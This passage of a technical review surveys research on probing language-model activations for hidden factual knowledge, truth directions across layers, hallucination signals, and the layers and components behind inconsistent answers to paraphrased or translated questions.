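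| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | no | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| George Eliot | yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Charlotte Brontë | no | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Thomas Hardy | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mary Ann Evans | yes | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives 6 pairs. Generation probability ranks "George Eliot" above Brontë and Hardy, but ranks "Mary Ann Evans" above none of the incorrect answers, so K = 2/6, or about 0.33. The probe score ranks both correct answers above all three incorrect ones, so K = 1. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a reliably higher K than every external score.

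K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. A probe might give 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one. If the model usually gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, the AUROC over all answers will be high, but K will be zero because the probe never ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one for the same question.

### Hidden knowledge in three models

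Gekhman and colleagues measured K for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using about 1,700 questions per model. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a musician's record label or a product's manufacturer, because such questions have a single answer that is hard to guess.

For each question, the study took the model's default answer and sampled 1,000 more. It added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it. Another language model judged which answers were correct. In a check against human labels, 91% to 100% of the answers this judge accepted were correct, depending on the type of question.

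The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the "correct" option when shown a proposed answer and asked whether that answer is correct. The internal score came from a logistic probe on the activations for the question and answer, at the layer that did best on about 200 development questions.

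The probe gave the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated it. Random scores would rarely do this, since questions about spouses, for instance, had more than 200 distinct wrong answers on average.

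Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. With two correct candidates and four incorrect ones, K was 0.375 by generation probability, 0.625 by P(True) and 1 by the probe, which ranked both correct candidates above all the incorrect ones. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it would have classified every candidate as wrong.

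The practical benefit was modest. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the one with the highest generation probability gave 22.3%. When the researchers ensured that the reference answer was among the candidates, accuracy with the probe reached 32.0%.

### Does the probe show what the model knows?

A probe is trained on labels, so its score could reflect something it learned from them. Gekhman and colleagues tried to prevent one form of this. If a probe is trained on a model's ordinary answers, the correct ones come mostly from questions whose answers the model has learned, and the wrong ones from questions whose answers it hasn't. The probe can then succeed by detecting whether the model has learned the answer, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained only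 on questions that the model answered correctly by default. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one, which they sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more common.

The probe may have learned another shortcut from this pairing, favouring the format of reference answers, because the researchers kept only correct answers that exactly matched the reference answer but allowed wrong answers in any form. This would help the probe recognise the reference answer when it was added to the candidates. Adding wrong answers in the same format, such as the reference answers to other questions, would test this. The small gain from choosing among sampled answers is less open to this objection because it doesn't depend on adding the reference answer.

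*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) makes the broader objection that most apparent hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. It had models judge whether candidate answers were valid, and ranked the candidates by the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". This difference scored between 0.887 and 0.980 without any training. A probe improved on it by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion.

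The models often failed because their threshold was wrong, which lowers accuracy but doesn't change the ranking. Adjusting the threshold was enough to fix this.

This is a strong objection to studies that compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy of a model's answers. It is weaker against *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the ranking, and P(True) ranks answers in the same order as the difference between the two logits. A shifted threshold therefore can't explain the 40% gap. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled question pairs and P(True) on none, so part of the gap may come from training. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also found that when models generated their own answers, ten surface features of the answer matched or beat the probes on transfer, so a text-only baseline would be useful here too.

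Another way to check a probe that predicts whether a target model's answers are correct is to train the same kind of probe on a different model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) does this for factual questions and mathematics. If a probe on the target model reaches an AUROC of 0.80 and the best probe on another model reaches 0.75, the target's own activations add 0.05, or 20% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. The rest of the probe's performance may come from something both models encode, such as how obscure the question is. Both models could also know the same fact, so a small difference doesn't show that the target model lacks knowledge.

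Ye and colleagues point out that studies of knowledge rarely check what the model saw in training. With open training data, a researcher could test the probe on facts missing from that data. If the probe did as well on those as on facts the model had seen, it would probably be detecting plausible answers, although a model can sometimes infer a fact it has never read.

### Truth directions from layer to layer

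Researchers usually look for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, called a truth direction. Early layer-by-layer studies suggested that the depth of this direction depends on the task. *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes on nine datasets and nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families. The probes classified statements about cities almost perfectly from fairly early layers. On a reasoning dataset, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and did not reliably exceed 0.7.

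One study concluded that models process simple concepts in earlier layers than complex ones. The argument is somewhat circular, because the researchers classified datasets as simple or complex partly by how early the probes succeeded. The classification also broadly matched how accurately another model answered the questions, but that model was right on only 77% of the city statements and 94% of the film reviews.

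Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, controlled difficulty more directly by varying the number of steps needed to judge a statement. They created nine tasks and trained a logistic probe on the last token's residual stream at every layer of four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The layer numbers below refer to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

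| Task | Example of a statement | Where the probe succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| F0: one fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | nearly perfect from layer 4 |
| F1: negation | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | early to middle layers |
| F2: two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | early to middle layers |
| F3: counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France | early to middle layers |
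| F4: counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | late, reaching about 0.8 |
| F5: two counts, six cities | Exactly 2 of six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | late |
| A1: one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | late |
| A2: two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | late, with true and false statements more mixed |
| A3: three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | late, with true and false statements most mixed |

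F3 resembles the simple factual tasks because a model can check whether both cities are in the country without counting. When Poulis and colleagues increased the list from two cities to three, the probe's AUROC fell from about 1.0 to near its level for five cities. Counting therefore seems to cause the difficulty more than list length.

### Why negation reverses the ranking

To test whether the nearly perfect score from layer 4 on simple facts means that the model already encodes truth there, Poulis and colleagues applied the probe from F0 to the negated statements of F1. In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC was close to 0, so it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated statements.

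A simple explanation is that the early probe detects whether the city and the country match. "Paris" and "France" match both in "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe that detects the match would therefore be right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one. If so, the early layers contain factual knowledge, but the model has not yet combined it with "not".

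Bürger and colleagues (2024) described such reversals with two directions. A general truth direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. A polarity-dependent direction separates them too, but in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements. To see how the two interact, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the average activation is

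h = t·a·g + t·p·b·u

where g is the general direction, u is the polarity-dependent one, both have length 1 and are perpendicular, and a and b are the sizes of the two effects. Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ along a·g + b·u, so a probe that learns from them will point roughly that way. Its score for any statement is then

score = t(a² + p·b²)

For affirmative statements this is t(a² + b²), which always has the right sign. For negated statements it is t(a² − b²), so the ranking reverses when b is larger than a.

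The measured shares of variance fit this account. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity-dependent direction's share was shrinking. The reversal should therefore end near layer 12, which agrees with the transfer results.

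Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 and proposed that models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues argue that this subspace reflects a transition between the early and later layers, not a general property of the model. Their evidence is good, and it illustrates the risk of studying one layer. Training a truth probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements also makes sense, because detecting whether the city matches the country in a statement like "Paris is not in France" then doesn't predict truth alone.

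### What transfers between tasks

At layer 25, a probe trained on F0 transferred well to negation and conjunction but poorly to counting. Training on a harder task didn't fix the poor transfer. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 itself scored 0.82. In arithmetic, a probe trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3.

A model can encode the truth of simple facts and of counting statements in different directions at the same layer. Even a probe trained on A3 may do badly, scoring just 0.59 at layer 25 under one prompt. The harder tasks also use longer statements, and the added length could itself make their truth harder to read from the activations.

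Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, so it is unclear whether the models can solve the harder tasks. If Llama misjudged about a fifth of the counting statements, a probe with an AUROC near 0.8 might be recovering nearly everything the model had computed about their truth. Researchers would need to ask the model to judge the same statements before concluding that its activations hold either more or less information than its output.

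### How an instruction changes the direction

Most of these results come from showing the model a statement on its own. Poulis and colleagues also tried asking the model to judge the statement, for example by putting "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it.

For simple facts, the truth directions from prompts with instructions were almost perpendicular to those from bare statements. The directions for arithmetic and counting also differed in the early and middle layers but became more similar near the final layer. Probes trained on bare factual statements often failed on prompts with instructions, and their performance dropped sharply at particular layers for F0 and F1.

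Yet the directions from different instructions were very similar, even when the model had to answer "True" or "False" under one instruction and "Yes" or "No" under another. This suggests that the directions reflect something more general than the model's next word.

Instructions also improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on A1 had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks without an instruction and 1.0 with one. A probe trained on A2 transferred weakly without instructions but reached 0.96 with them. In the Gemma models, the clearest improvement was instead in transfer from counting tasks to simple facts. No instruction made truth directions transfer well to the hardest factual tasks in any of the four models.

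With the instruction but without "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those from bare statements. Replacing the instruction with "Green table running bright." and keeping "Answer:" changed the directions somewhat but didn't improve transfer. The model seems to form the shared direction when the prompt includes both an instruction to judge the statement and a cue to answer. A layer and direction found with one prompt may not work on another, so a probe for ordinary conversations needs training data in conversational format.

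### Signals from the question and from the answer

For answer correctness, the relevant token is less obvious, because a model may surround its answer with other text. A model asked "What is the capital of South Carolina?" might reply "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education". Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the exact answer, here "Columbia", rather than at the end of the reply.

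A correctness signal at that token could come from the relation between question and answer, or from the answer alone. SAT Probe, an early method from 2023, used the relation. It predicted factual errors from how strongly a model attended to the words in the question that constrained the answer.

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities on 12 models and four question-answering datasets. They trained probes to detect hallucinated answers, then blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it did not.

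Blocking randomly chosen question words had much smaller effects. When the researchers removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone, predictions changed substantially for question-anchored cases and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. When they replaced the subject of the question so that a correct answer became wrong, the probes detected the change much more often in question-anchored cases.

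Luo and colleagues found that question-anchored answers were more often correct and involved better-known entities. They suggest that models rely on the question when they have the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in the answer when they don't.

A simpler explanation for the difference could be that, without the key words, the probe labels nearly every answer a hallucination. Answers that already had this label would keep it and count as answer-anchored, while answers originally labelled correct would switch and count as question-anchored. The question-anchored group would then contain more correct answers even if the model handled all answers the same way. Comparing the groups only among answers with the same original label would address this.

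The distinction improved detection. On the PopQA dataset with Llama-3-8B, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.887. Training a separate probe for each group and combining their predictions raised this to 0.921, compared with 0.891 for two ordinary probes. A method that also adjusted the attention from answer to question reached 0.940. These gains suggest that the groups differ in some useful way, although not necessarily in how much the model knows.

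P(True) did much worse here than in *Inside-Out*. On Llama-3-8B its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56, at or barely above chance. Unlike the models in *Inside-Out*, this version of Llama was not instruction-tuned, so it may have been bad at following the prompt. Such a weak external score would make the model appear to have a lot of hidden knowledge.

These results make the exact answer token a sensible first choice for probing, with the question included in the input. Testing the probe with the question removed is also useful. If "Columbia" gets the same score without the question, the probe may be measuring how plausible or familiar the answer is, and it could also classify "Columbia" as correct for the capital of North Carolina.

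A probe at the token just before the answer has no access to the answer, so it can only predict whether the model is about to be right. Luo and colleagues found a similar split into two groups at this token. The name "answer-anchored" can't be accurate there, and the signal must come from the rest of the prompt or the beginning of the reply.

### Probes on more realistic answers

Many truth datasets contain false statements that no capable model would produce, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) examined how much probes depend on these easy examples.

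They first repeated a study by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) and confirmed its results. Azaria and Mitchell had trained small neural networks on statements about several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training. In the repeated study, the best average accuracy was about 0.83 for Llama 2-7b, at layer 16 of 32, and 0.71 for OPT-6.7b, at layer 20. But on 245 statements that OPT generated, the last layer and layer 28 did best, with AUROCs of about 0.77, compared with 0.68 at layer 16. A layer that works well on template sentences may therefore be a poor choice for a model's own text.

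Servedio and colleagues then made the false statements more plausible by choosing ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true statement, or a higher one. At layer 16 of Llama, the accuracy of probes trained on the original data fell to 0.74, while probes trained on the new data reached 0.77. The probes still worked fairly well, so they were detecting more than how probable a sentence was.

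The hardest test used the models' own answers to trivia questions. The researchers asked each question ten times and kept those that the model answered correctly about half the time. Because each question had both right and wrong answers, a probe couldn't succeed by recognising easy questions. Probe accuracy averaged 0.56 to 0.59 for Llama and 0.56 to 0.58 for OPT, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Adjusting the cut-off didn't help noticeably.

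This result is much less encouraging than the one in *Inside-Out*, but the two are compatible. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions on which the model's answers varied, so it may have been guessing. They also tested older models and required the probes to work on trivia from a source not used to train them.

Their measure was also stricter. Suppose a probe gives the right and wrong answers to one question scores of 0.3 and 0.1, and those to another 0.9 and 0.7. It ranks both pairs correctly, so K is 1 for each question, but no single cut-off separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Such a probe could help a model choose among its own candidate answers, but it would be unreliable as an alarm that judges one answer at a time.

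## Finding the layers tied to output consistency

A model can answer a question correctly but get it wrong when the question is reworded. To find the layers responsible for this inconsistency, researchers need pairs of equivalent prompts and a rule for deciding whether the model's answers to each pair are consistent.

### Measuring agreement

The pairwise agreement rate can measure consistency across paraphrases, repeated samples, languages or answer formats, such as a one-sentence reply and a long text that contains the same fact. If the k-th distinct answer appears nₖ times among n answers, the rate is

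agreement = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose five wordings produce the answers A, A, A, B and B. Of the ten possible pairs, three are both A and one is both B, so four pairs agree and the agreement rate is 0.4. If the last answer were C instead of B, the most common answer would still make up 60% of the answers, but the agreement rate would fall to 0.3. The rate doesn't depend on which answer, if any, is correct.

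Many studies use other measures, which can miss some kinds of inconsistency or count some errors as agreement:

| What varies | Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Spread of accuracy across wordings | Individual answers may change while accuracy stays the same |
| Sample | Share of reruns that repeat an answer | The repeated answer may be wrong |
| Language | Overlap between the facts answered correctly | Agreement on a wrong answer doesn't count |
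| Format | Whether both answers are right or both are wrong | Two different wrong answers count as consistent |

The first of these can miss inconsistency completely. Suppose a model gets only the first 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions right under one wording and only the other 50 right under another. Every answer has changed, but accuracy is 50% both times, so the spread is zero.

Flip rates also depend on whether they are calculated per question or per pair of a question and one of its paraphrases. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) distinguish these two rates in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. If one of a question's four paraphrases changes the answer, the flip rate for that question is 100% at the question level and 25% at the pair level.

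Testing more paraphrases also finds more failures. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors. They tested these on factual questions that each model had first answered correctly. For GPT-5, a single paraphrase caused an error on 9.9% of the questions in one dataset, and at least one of five did so on 26.0%. If failures were independent and equally likely on every question, the second figure would be about 41%, so they seem to cluster on certain questions. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%. These rates probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, because the paraphrasing model was trained to cause errors.

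### Agreement, activations and correctness

A model can give the same answer to two prompts from quite different internal states. For yes-or-no questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan measure the margin, which is the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Margins of 6 and 1 both produce "Yes", while margins of 0.2 and −0.2 produce opposite answers despite being much closer together. The average margin difference therefore reveals instability that a flip rate misses, and a flip by itself doesn't show that the model processed the two prompts very differently.

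Similar activations don't show that a model has retrieved the same fact for two prompts. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, compared LLaMA2-7B's activations at the last token of questions in different languages. For questions about the same fact, the average cosine similarity peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers. But until about layer 12, a question about the capital of Canada was nearly as similar to one about the capital of Spain as to the same question in another language. Some of the similarity in the earliest layers came from punctuation, because all the prompts except the Japanese and Chinese ones ended with the same colon token. A similarity profile therefore needs a baseline of questions with different answers.

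Improving consistency can also make a model less accurate. In *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on questions about capitals. The average similarity of its answers across different wordings of a question rose from 0.73 to 0.91, but its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 70.9%.

### From flipped answers to candidate layers

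A search for the layers behind inconsistency can follow these steps:

1. Write several equivalent prompts for each question and record the model's answers.
2. Pair the prompts and label each pair according to whether the answers agree or flip.
3. Compare the activations of the two prompts at corresponding tokens, such as the last one.
4. Shortlist the components whose activations distinguish flips from agreements.
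5. Patch or steer those components, along with some others for comparison.
6. Measure both agreement and accuracy on new questions and new wordings.

All pairs from one question should stay in the same data split, as should all statements about one entity when training truth probes. It also helps to separate pairs that agree on the right answer from pairs that agree on a wrong one, because if most agreeing pairs are correct, a probe for agreement may detect correctness instead.

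### Locating consistency in Llama 2

Yang and colleagues followed most of these steps with Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers. They used three classification tasks (the sentiment of film reviews, whether two sentences mean the same, and yes-or-no questions about a passage) and two sets of open questions, one about sports and one about capitals. For each classification task, GPT-4 wrote 30 versions of the instruction, 24 for training and 6 for testing. Applying the 24 training versions to the same review gives 24 prompts, which form 276 pairs. From all such pairs, they sampled 250 whose answers agreed and 250 whose answers differed.

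They then trained a linear classifier for each attention head and each MLP to predict whether the two answers agreed. Each classifier's input was the component's output at the last token of the first prompt, concatenated with its output at the last token of the second. They trained the classifiers on four fifths of the pairs. A component's locating accuracy is its classifier's accuracy on the remaining fifth.

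Components with high locating accuracy were mostly in layers 11 to 32 for both film reviews and capitals. In the early layers, accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance for balanced labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that early components treat equivalent prompts as identical and have negligible influence on consistency. But the classifiers only had access to the last token, so they could not detect any difference in how the early layers process two wordings at other tokens. Attention might bring such a difference to the last token only in later layers.

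The classifier is also poorly suited to detecting agreement. Suppose one number in a head's output is 1 when the model is about to answer "positive" and −1 when it is about to answer "negative". For a pair of outputs, the answers agree when the numbers are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and differ when they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A linear classifier relies on a weighted sum of the two numbers, so it can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. High locating accuracy may therefore come from detecting something other than agreement, such as an instruction or a kind of review that often causes flips. Giving the classifier the elementwise product of the two outputs would let it detect agreement directly.

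The ranking of individual components is also noisy. With 32 heads per layer, the method tests 1,056 components on about 100 pairs each. If none of them contained information and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 66% on average. Noise can't explain why the high scores were concentrated in the later layers, but it could easily affect which heads rank highest.

### What editing these components changed

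Because a good classifier doesn't show that a component matters, Yang and colleagues also intervened. They took the components with the highest locating accuracy, most of which were attention heads, and added a fixed vector to the output of each:

h ← h + α(μ_agree − μ_all)

Here μ_agree is the component's average output on prompts from agreeing pairs, μ_all is its average over all pairs, and α was 5. Because about half the pairs agree, the term in brackets is roughly half the difference between the means for agreeing and disagreeing pairs. On film reviews, editing 25 components worked best, and accuracy declined when 35 or more were edited.

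Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LF-Steering*, used the same model and tasks but changed sparse features instead of heads. They suspected that a single head mixes many unrelated features, so that editing it has side effects. They first chose one layer by its locating accuracy, using classifiers on each layer's whole hidden state. Layers 17 to 32 scored relatively high, and early layers scored about 65%. The early layers thus look more informative than they did in the separate tests of heads and MLPs.

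For the chosen layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder that turns the 4,096 dimensions into 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active at a time. They collected 500 pairs of prompts in which the model answered one wording correctly and the other incorrectly. They treated features that differed strongly within these pairs as relevant, and steered the model by increasing those features wherever they were active.

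The table gives accuracy in percent. For the first three tasks, the second number is the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings, so lower is better. For the last two, it is the average similarity between answers, so higher is better.

| Task | Original model | Edited heads and MLPs | *LF-Steering* | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | 67.2 ± 5.4 | 68.6 ± 4.5 | 68.4 ± 4.4 | 80.1 ± 2.4 |
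| Film reviews | 85.7 ± 4.9 | 89.9 ± 4.5 | 90.1 ± 3.1 | 91.4 ± 1.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 46.4 ± 10.6 | 57.5 ± 5.1 | 66.4 ± 3.4 | 81.8 ± 3.9 |
| Sports | 50.8, 0.79 | 53.2, 0.80 | 64.4, 0.78 | 74.0, 0.95 |
| Capitals | 73.3, 0.73 | 74.4, 0.77 | 75.2, 0.83 | 70.9, 0.91 |

Editing heads and MLPs improved every score, but some gains were tiny. On the sentence-meaning task, for example, the edited model got about six more of the 408 test prompts right. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples made the model more consistent on all five tasks and more accurate on all but capitals, but took 12 to 23 times as much computing time as the edit. On sports questions, *LF-Steering* raised accuracy by almost 14 points, but the answers became no more similar to one another, so greater accuracy doesn't guarantee greater consistency.

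Comparisons with random edits support the choice of components. On the sentence-meaning task, editing the same number of randomly chosen components lowered accuracy to 61.5% and doubled the standard deviation to 10.9. Editing the selected components in random directions gave an accuracy of 64.5% and a standard deviation of 6.2. The targeted edits therefore did more than disturb the model, at least on this task.

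The comparison with a random layer in *LF-Steering* is less clear. On the yes-or-no questions, steering a randomly chosen layer gave an accuracy of 58.4% with a standard deviation of 8.0. This is worse than steering the selected layer but much better than the original model, which had an accuracy of 46.4% with a standard deviation of 10.6. Steering other layers therefore also seems to help, which makes sense because each layer receives the residual stream from the ones before it.

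Part of the gain may also come from how Yang and colleagues built the classification test sets that *LF-Steering* reused. They ran the original model on each item with six new instructions. If all six answers agreed, they kept one prompt at random; otherwise, they kept one for each distinct answer. On questions that the original model usually got right, this rule gives its rare mistakes more weight. A changed model could therefore score higher without being better overall. Choosing the test set without looking at the original model's answers would avoid this.

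The steering formula in *LF-Steering* averages the absolute differences between a feature's activity on wordings the model answered correctly and on those it answered incorrectly. This average is never negative, so steering increases a feature even if it was more active when the model answered incorrectly. One of the selected features responded to phrases such as "provides the answer to the question?" in the instructions. Strengthening it might help the model follow the instruction rather than make its knowledge more stable. Counting replies that weren't a plain "yes" or "no" would help to test this.

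### A flip in a medical model

Sadanandan and Behzadan examined individual flips more closely in MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. They collected 158 cases, named FlipBank, in which the model gave opposite answers to two equivalent questions about the same chest X-ray. A case qualified only if a separate language model rated the two questions as nearly identical in meaning and both answers were clearly "yes" or "no".

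In one case, "Is there pleural effusion?" produced a margin of 8.75, a confident "Yes", while "Is pleural fluid present?" produced −0.625, a weak "No". At the last token of layer 17, sparse-autoencoder feature 3818 was 0 for the first question and 268 for the second. Removing this difference from the second run raised its margin to 2.0, which restored the "Yes" and recovered 28% of the 9.375 gap between the two margins. Patching ten other features recovered 8% on average.

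This comparison is weaker than it looks because the ten features had hardly changed between the two questions, so patching them was unlikely to have much effect. Features that had changed by a similar amount would have been a better control. Sadanandan and Behzadan present the patching result as a demonstration on one case. They examined only layer 17, so the result doesn't show that this layer matters more than others.

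It is also unclear what feature 3818 represents. On a fixed image, it was strongly active for questions such as "Is there radiographic evidence of pneumothorax?" and zero for questions about ruling a finding out. The researchers therefore suggest that it distinguishes questions about presence from questions about absence. But both questions in the example ask about presence, and the feature was zero for one of them. The researchers suggest that the different grammar may explain this, in which case the feature depends on more than whether a question asks about presence or absence.

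To reduce flips in general, they trained LoRA adapters, small additions to the weights of selected layers. Their first attempt rewarded only consistency, and the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question. They then used a loss that also rewards correct answers:

L = ½[KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)] − λ[log p(y) + log p′(y)]

where p and p′ are the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" under the two wordings, y is the correct answer and λ was 1. The first part is zero whenever p and p′ are the same, even if both are wrong. The second part prevents this solution because it penalises wrong answers.

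With adapters in layers 15 to 19, flips on 158 test questions (a different set from FlipBank) fell from 23 to 7, and the average margin difference fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130. On X-rays from another hospital dataset, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

The researchers had chosen layers 15 to 19 because feature 3818 is in layer 17. But on a validation set where the original margin difference was 1.87, adapters in layers 0 to 10 reduced it to 0.26, compared with 0.38 for layers 15 to 19 and 0.70 for layers 25 to 33. All three sets of adapters eliminated flips on this validation set. The comparison isn't fully controlled because the ranges contain different numbers of layers, but the result resembles those on knowledge editing, where the best layer to edit often differed from the layer where tracing found the fact. An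 early change can prevent a difference between wordings from reaching layer 17.

### Where paraphrases diverge

Yu and colleagues looked for the depth at which paraphrasing a question changes the model's answer. At each layer of Qwen2.5-3B, they used the logit lens to compare the first token of the right answer with the first token of the wrong answer that the model gave to the paraphrase. In one case, the right answer was "Greek", but two paraphrases led to "film" and "English". In the early and middle layers, the comparison gave similar results for the original question and its paraphrases. In the later layers, the model increasingly favoured "Greek" when given the original question, but favoured the wrong answer when given a paraphrase.

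The researchers show only a few such cases and don't claim that these cases prove a cause. The final layer has to show a shift in every case, because the wrong token is defined as the one the model produced after the paraphrase. The logit lens often fails to show information that early layers already contain, so the two runs may have diverged much earlier than the layer where the shift appears.

One way to test this is to patch the last token's activation from the original run into the paraphrased run, one layer at a time. If patching in the layer 12 activation restored "Greek", the two runs would already differ by layer 12 in a way that affects the answer.

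### Losing an answer between languages

Comparisons between languages give better evidence for late divergence. Wang and colleagues built KLAR, a dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, with questions such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". They analysed 12 of the languages in LLaMA2-7B and 7 in BLOOM-560M, a smaller model with less English in its training data. In LLaMA2, the overlap between the facts answered correctly in each language was 89% for English and Spanish but 62% for English and Chinese.

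Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the correct answer in the question's language and in English. In LLaMA2, both versions rose in rank from around layer 12. At about layer 28, the English version began to fall while the other continued to rise. They infer that the model first retrieves the answer in a form largely independent of the question's language, then converts it to that language in the last few layers.

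They then examined facts that the models got right in English but wrong in another language. The correct answer rose through the middle layers as before, but a wrong answer overtook it near the end. For example, when asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, LLaMA2 answered "La Haya" (The Hague) instead of "Ámsterdam". In individual cases like this, the English form of the correct answer often ranked first before the final layers.

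The averages are less conclusive than these examples because they include the wrong answer only in the question's language. If "The Hague" also ranked high in English in the middle layers, the error might have begun before the change of language. Tracking the English form of the wrong answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

To test the role of the last layers, Wang and colleagues replaced them with a linear map from an earlier layer to the final one. They fitted one map per language, using only questions the model answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, and consistency between languages also improved. This is good evidence that the last layers cause some of the errors. But the map corrected only about a sixth of LLaMA2's wrong answers. It also started at layer 30, after the apparent change of language had begun,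 so it can't show how much of the problem starts at layer 28.

### Short and long answers

A model can also answer a question correctly on its own but get the same fact wrong in a longer answer. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models five questions on each of 600 topics, first separately and then all in one prompt. For almost every model, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of the facts. In every model, both were wrong more often than both were right. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth.

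The researchers then compared the components that contributed to the two answers in four small Qwen models. They set the output of each attention head and MLP to zero and measured how far the logit of an answer token fell. For each token, they added components in order of importance until these recovered 90% of the original logit. This set of components is the token's circuit. Short and long answers contain different numbers of tokens, so the researchers matched the tokens with an optimal-transport method before comparing their circuits.

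The two circuits shared 31.6% of their combined components for facts answered correctly in both formats and 27.2% for facts answered correctly in only one. A classifier using this overlap and five other similarity measures predicted a fact's group with 76% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.81. The best single measure, which compares the importance rankings of attention components for the two answers, had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.83.

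ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistent answers come from different internal mechanisms. However, a right and a wrong answer usually consist of different words, and different words may need different components whatever caused the error. A simple comparison of the two answers' text could perhaps predict the groups just as well. Different circuits also don't necessarily produce different answers, since causal tracing can point to different layers for the same fact when only the wording changes. A fairer comparison would measure the circuits for the same correct token in both formats, including where the model didn't produce it.

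### Predicting consistency from one run

Measuring consistency directly takes many runs of a model, so a probe that could predict it from a single run would be useful. One target for such a probe is semantic entropy. A researcher samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. For A, A, A, B, B, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is about 0.97 bits. If all five answers agree, it is zero.

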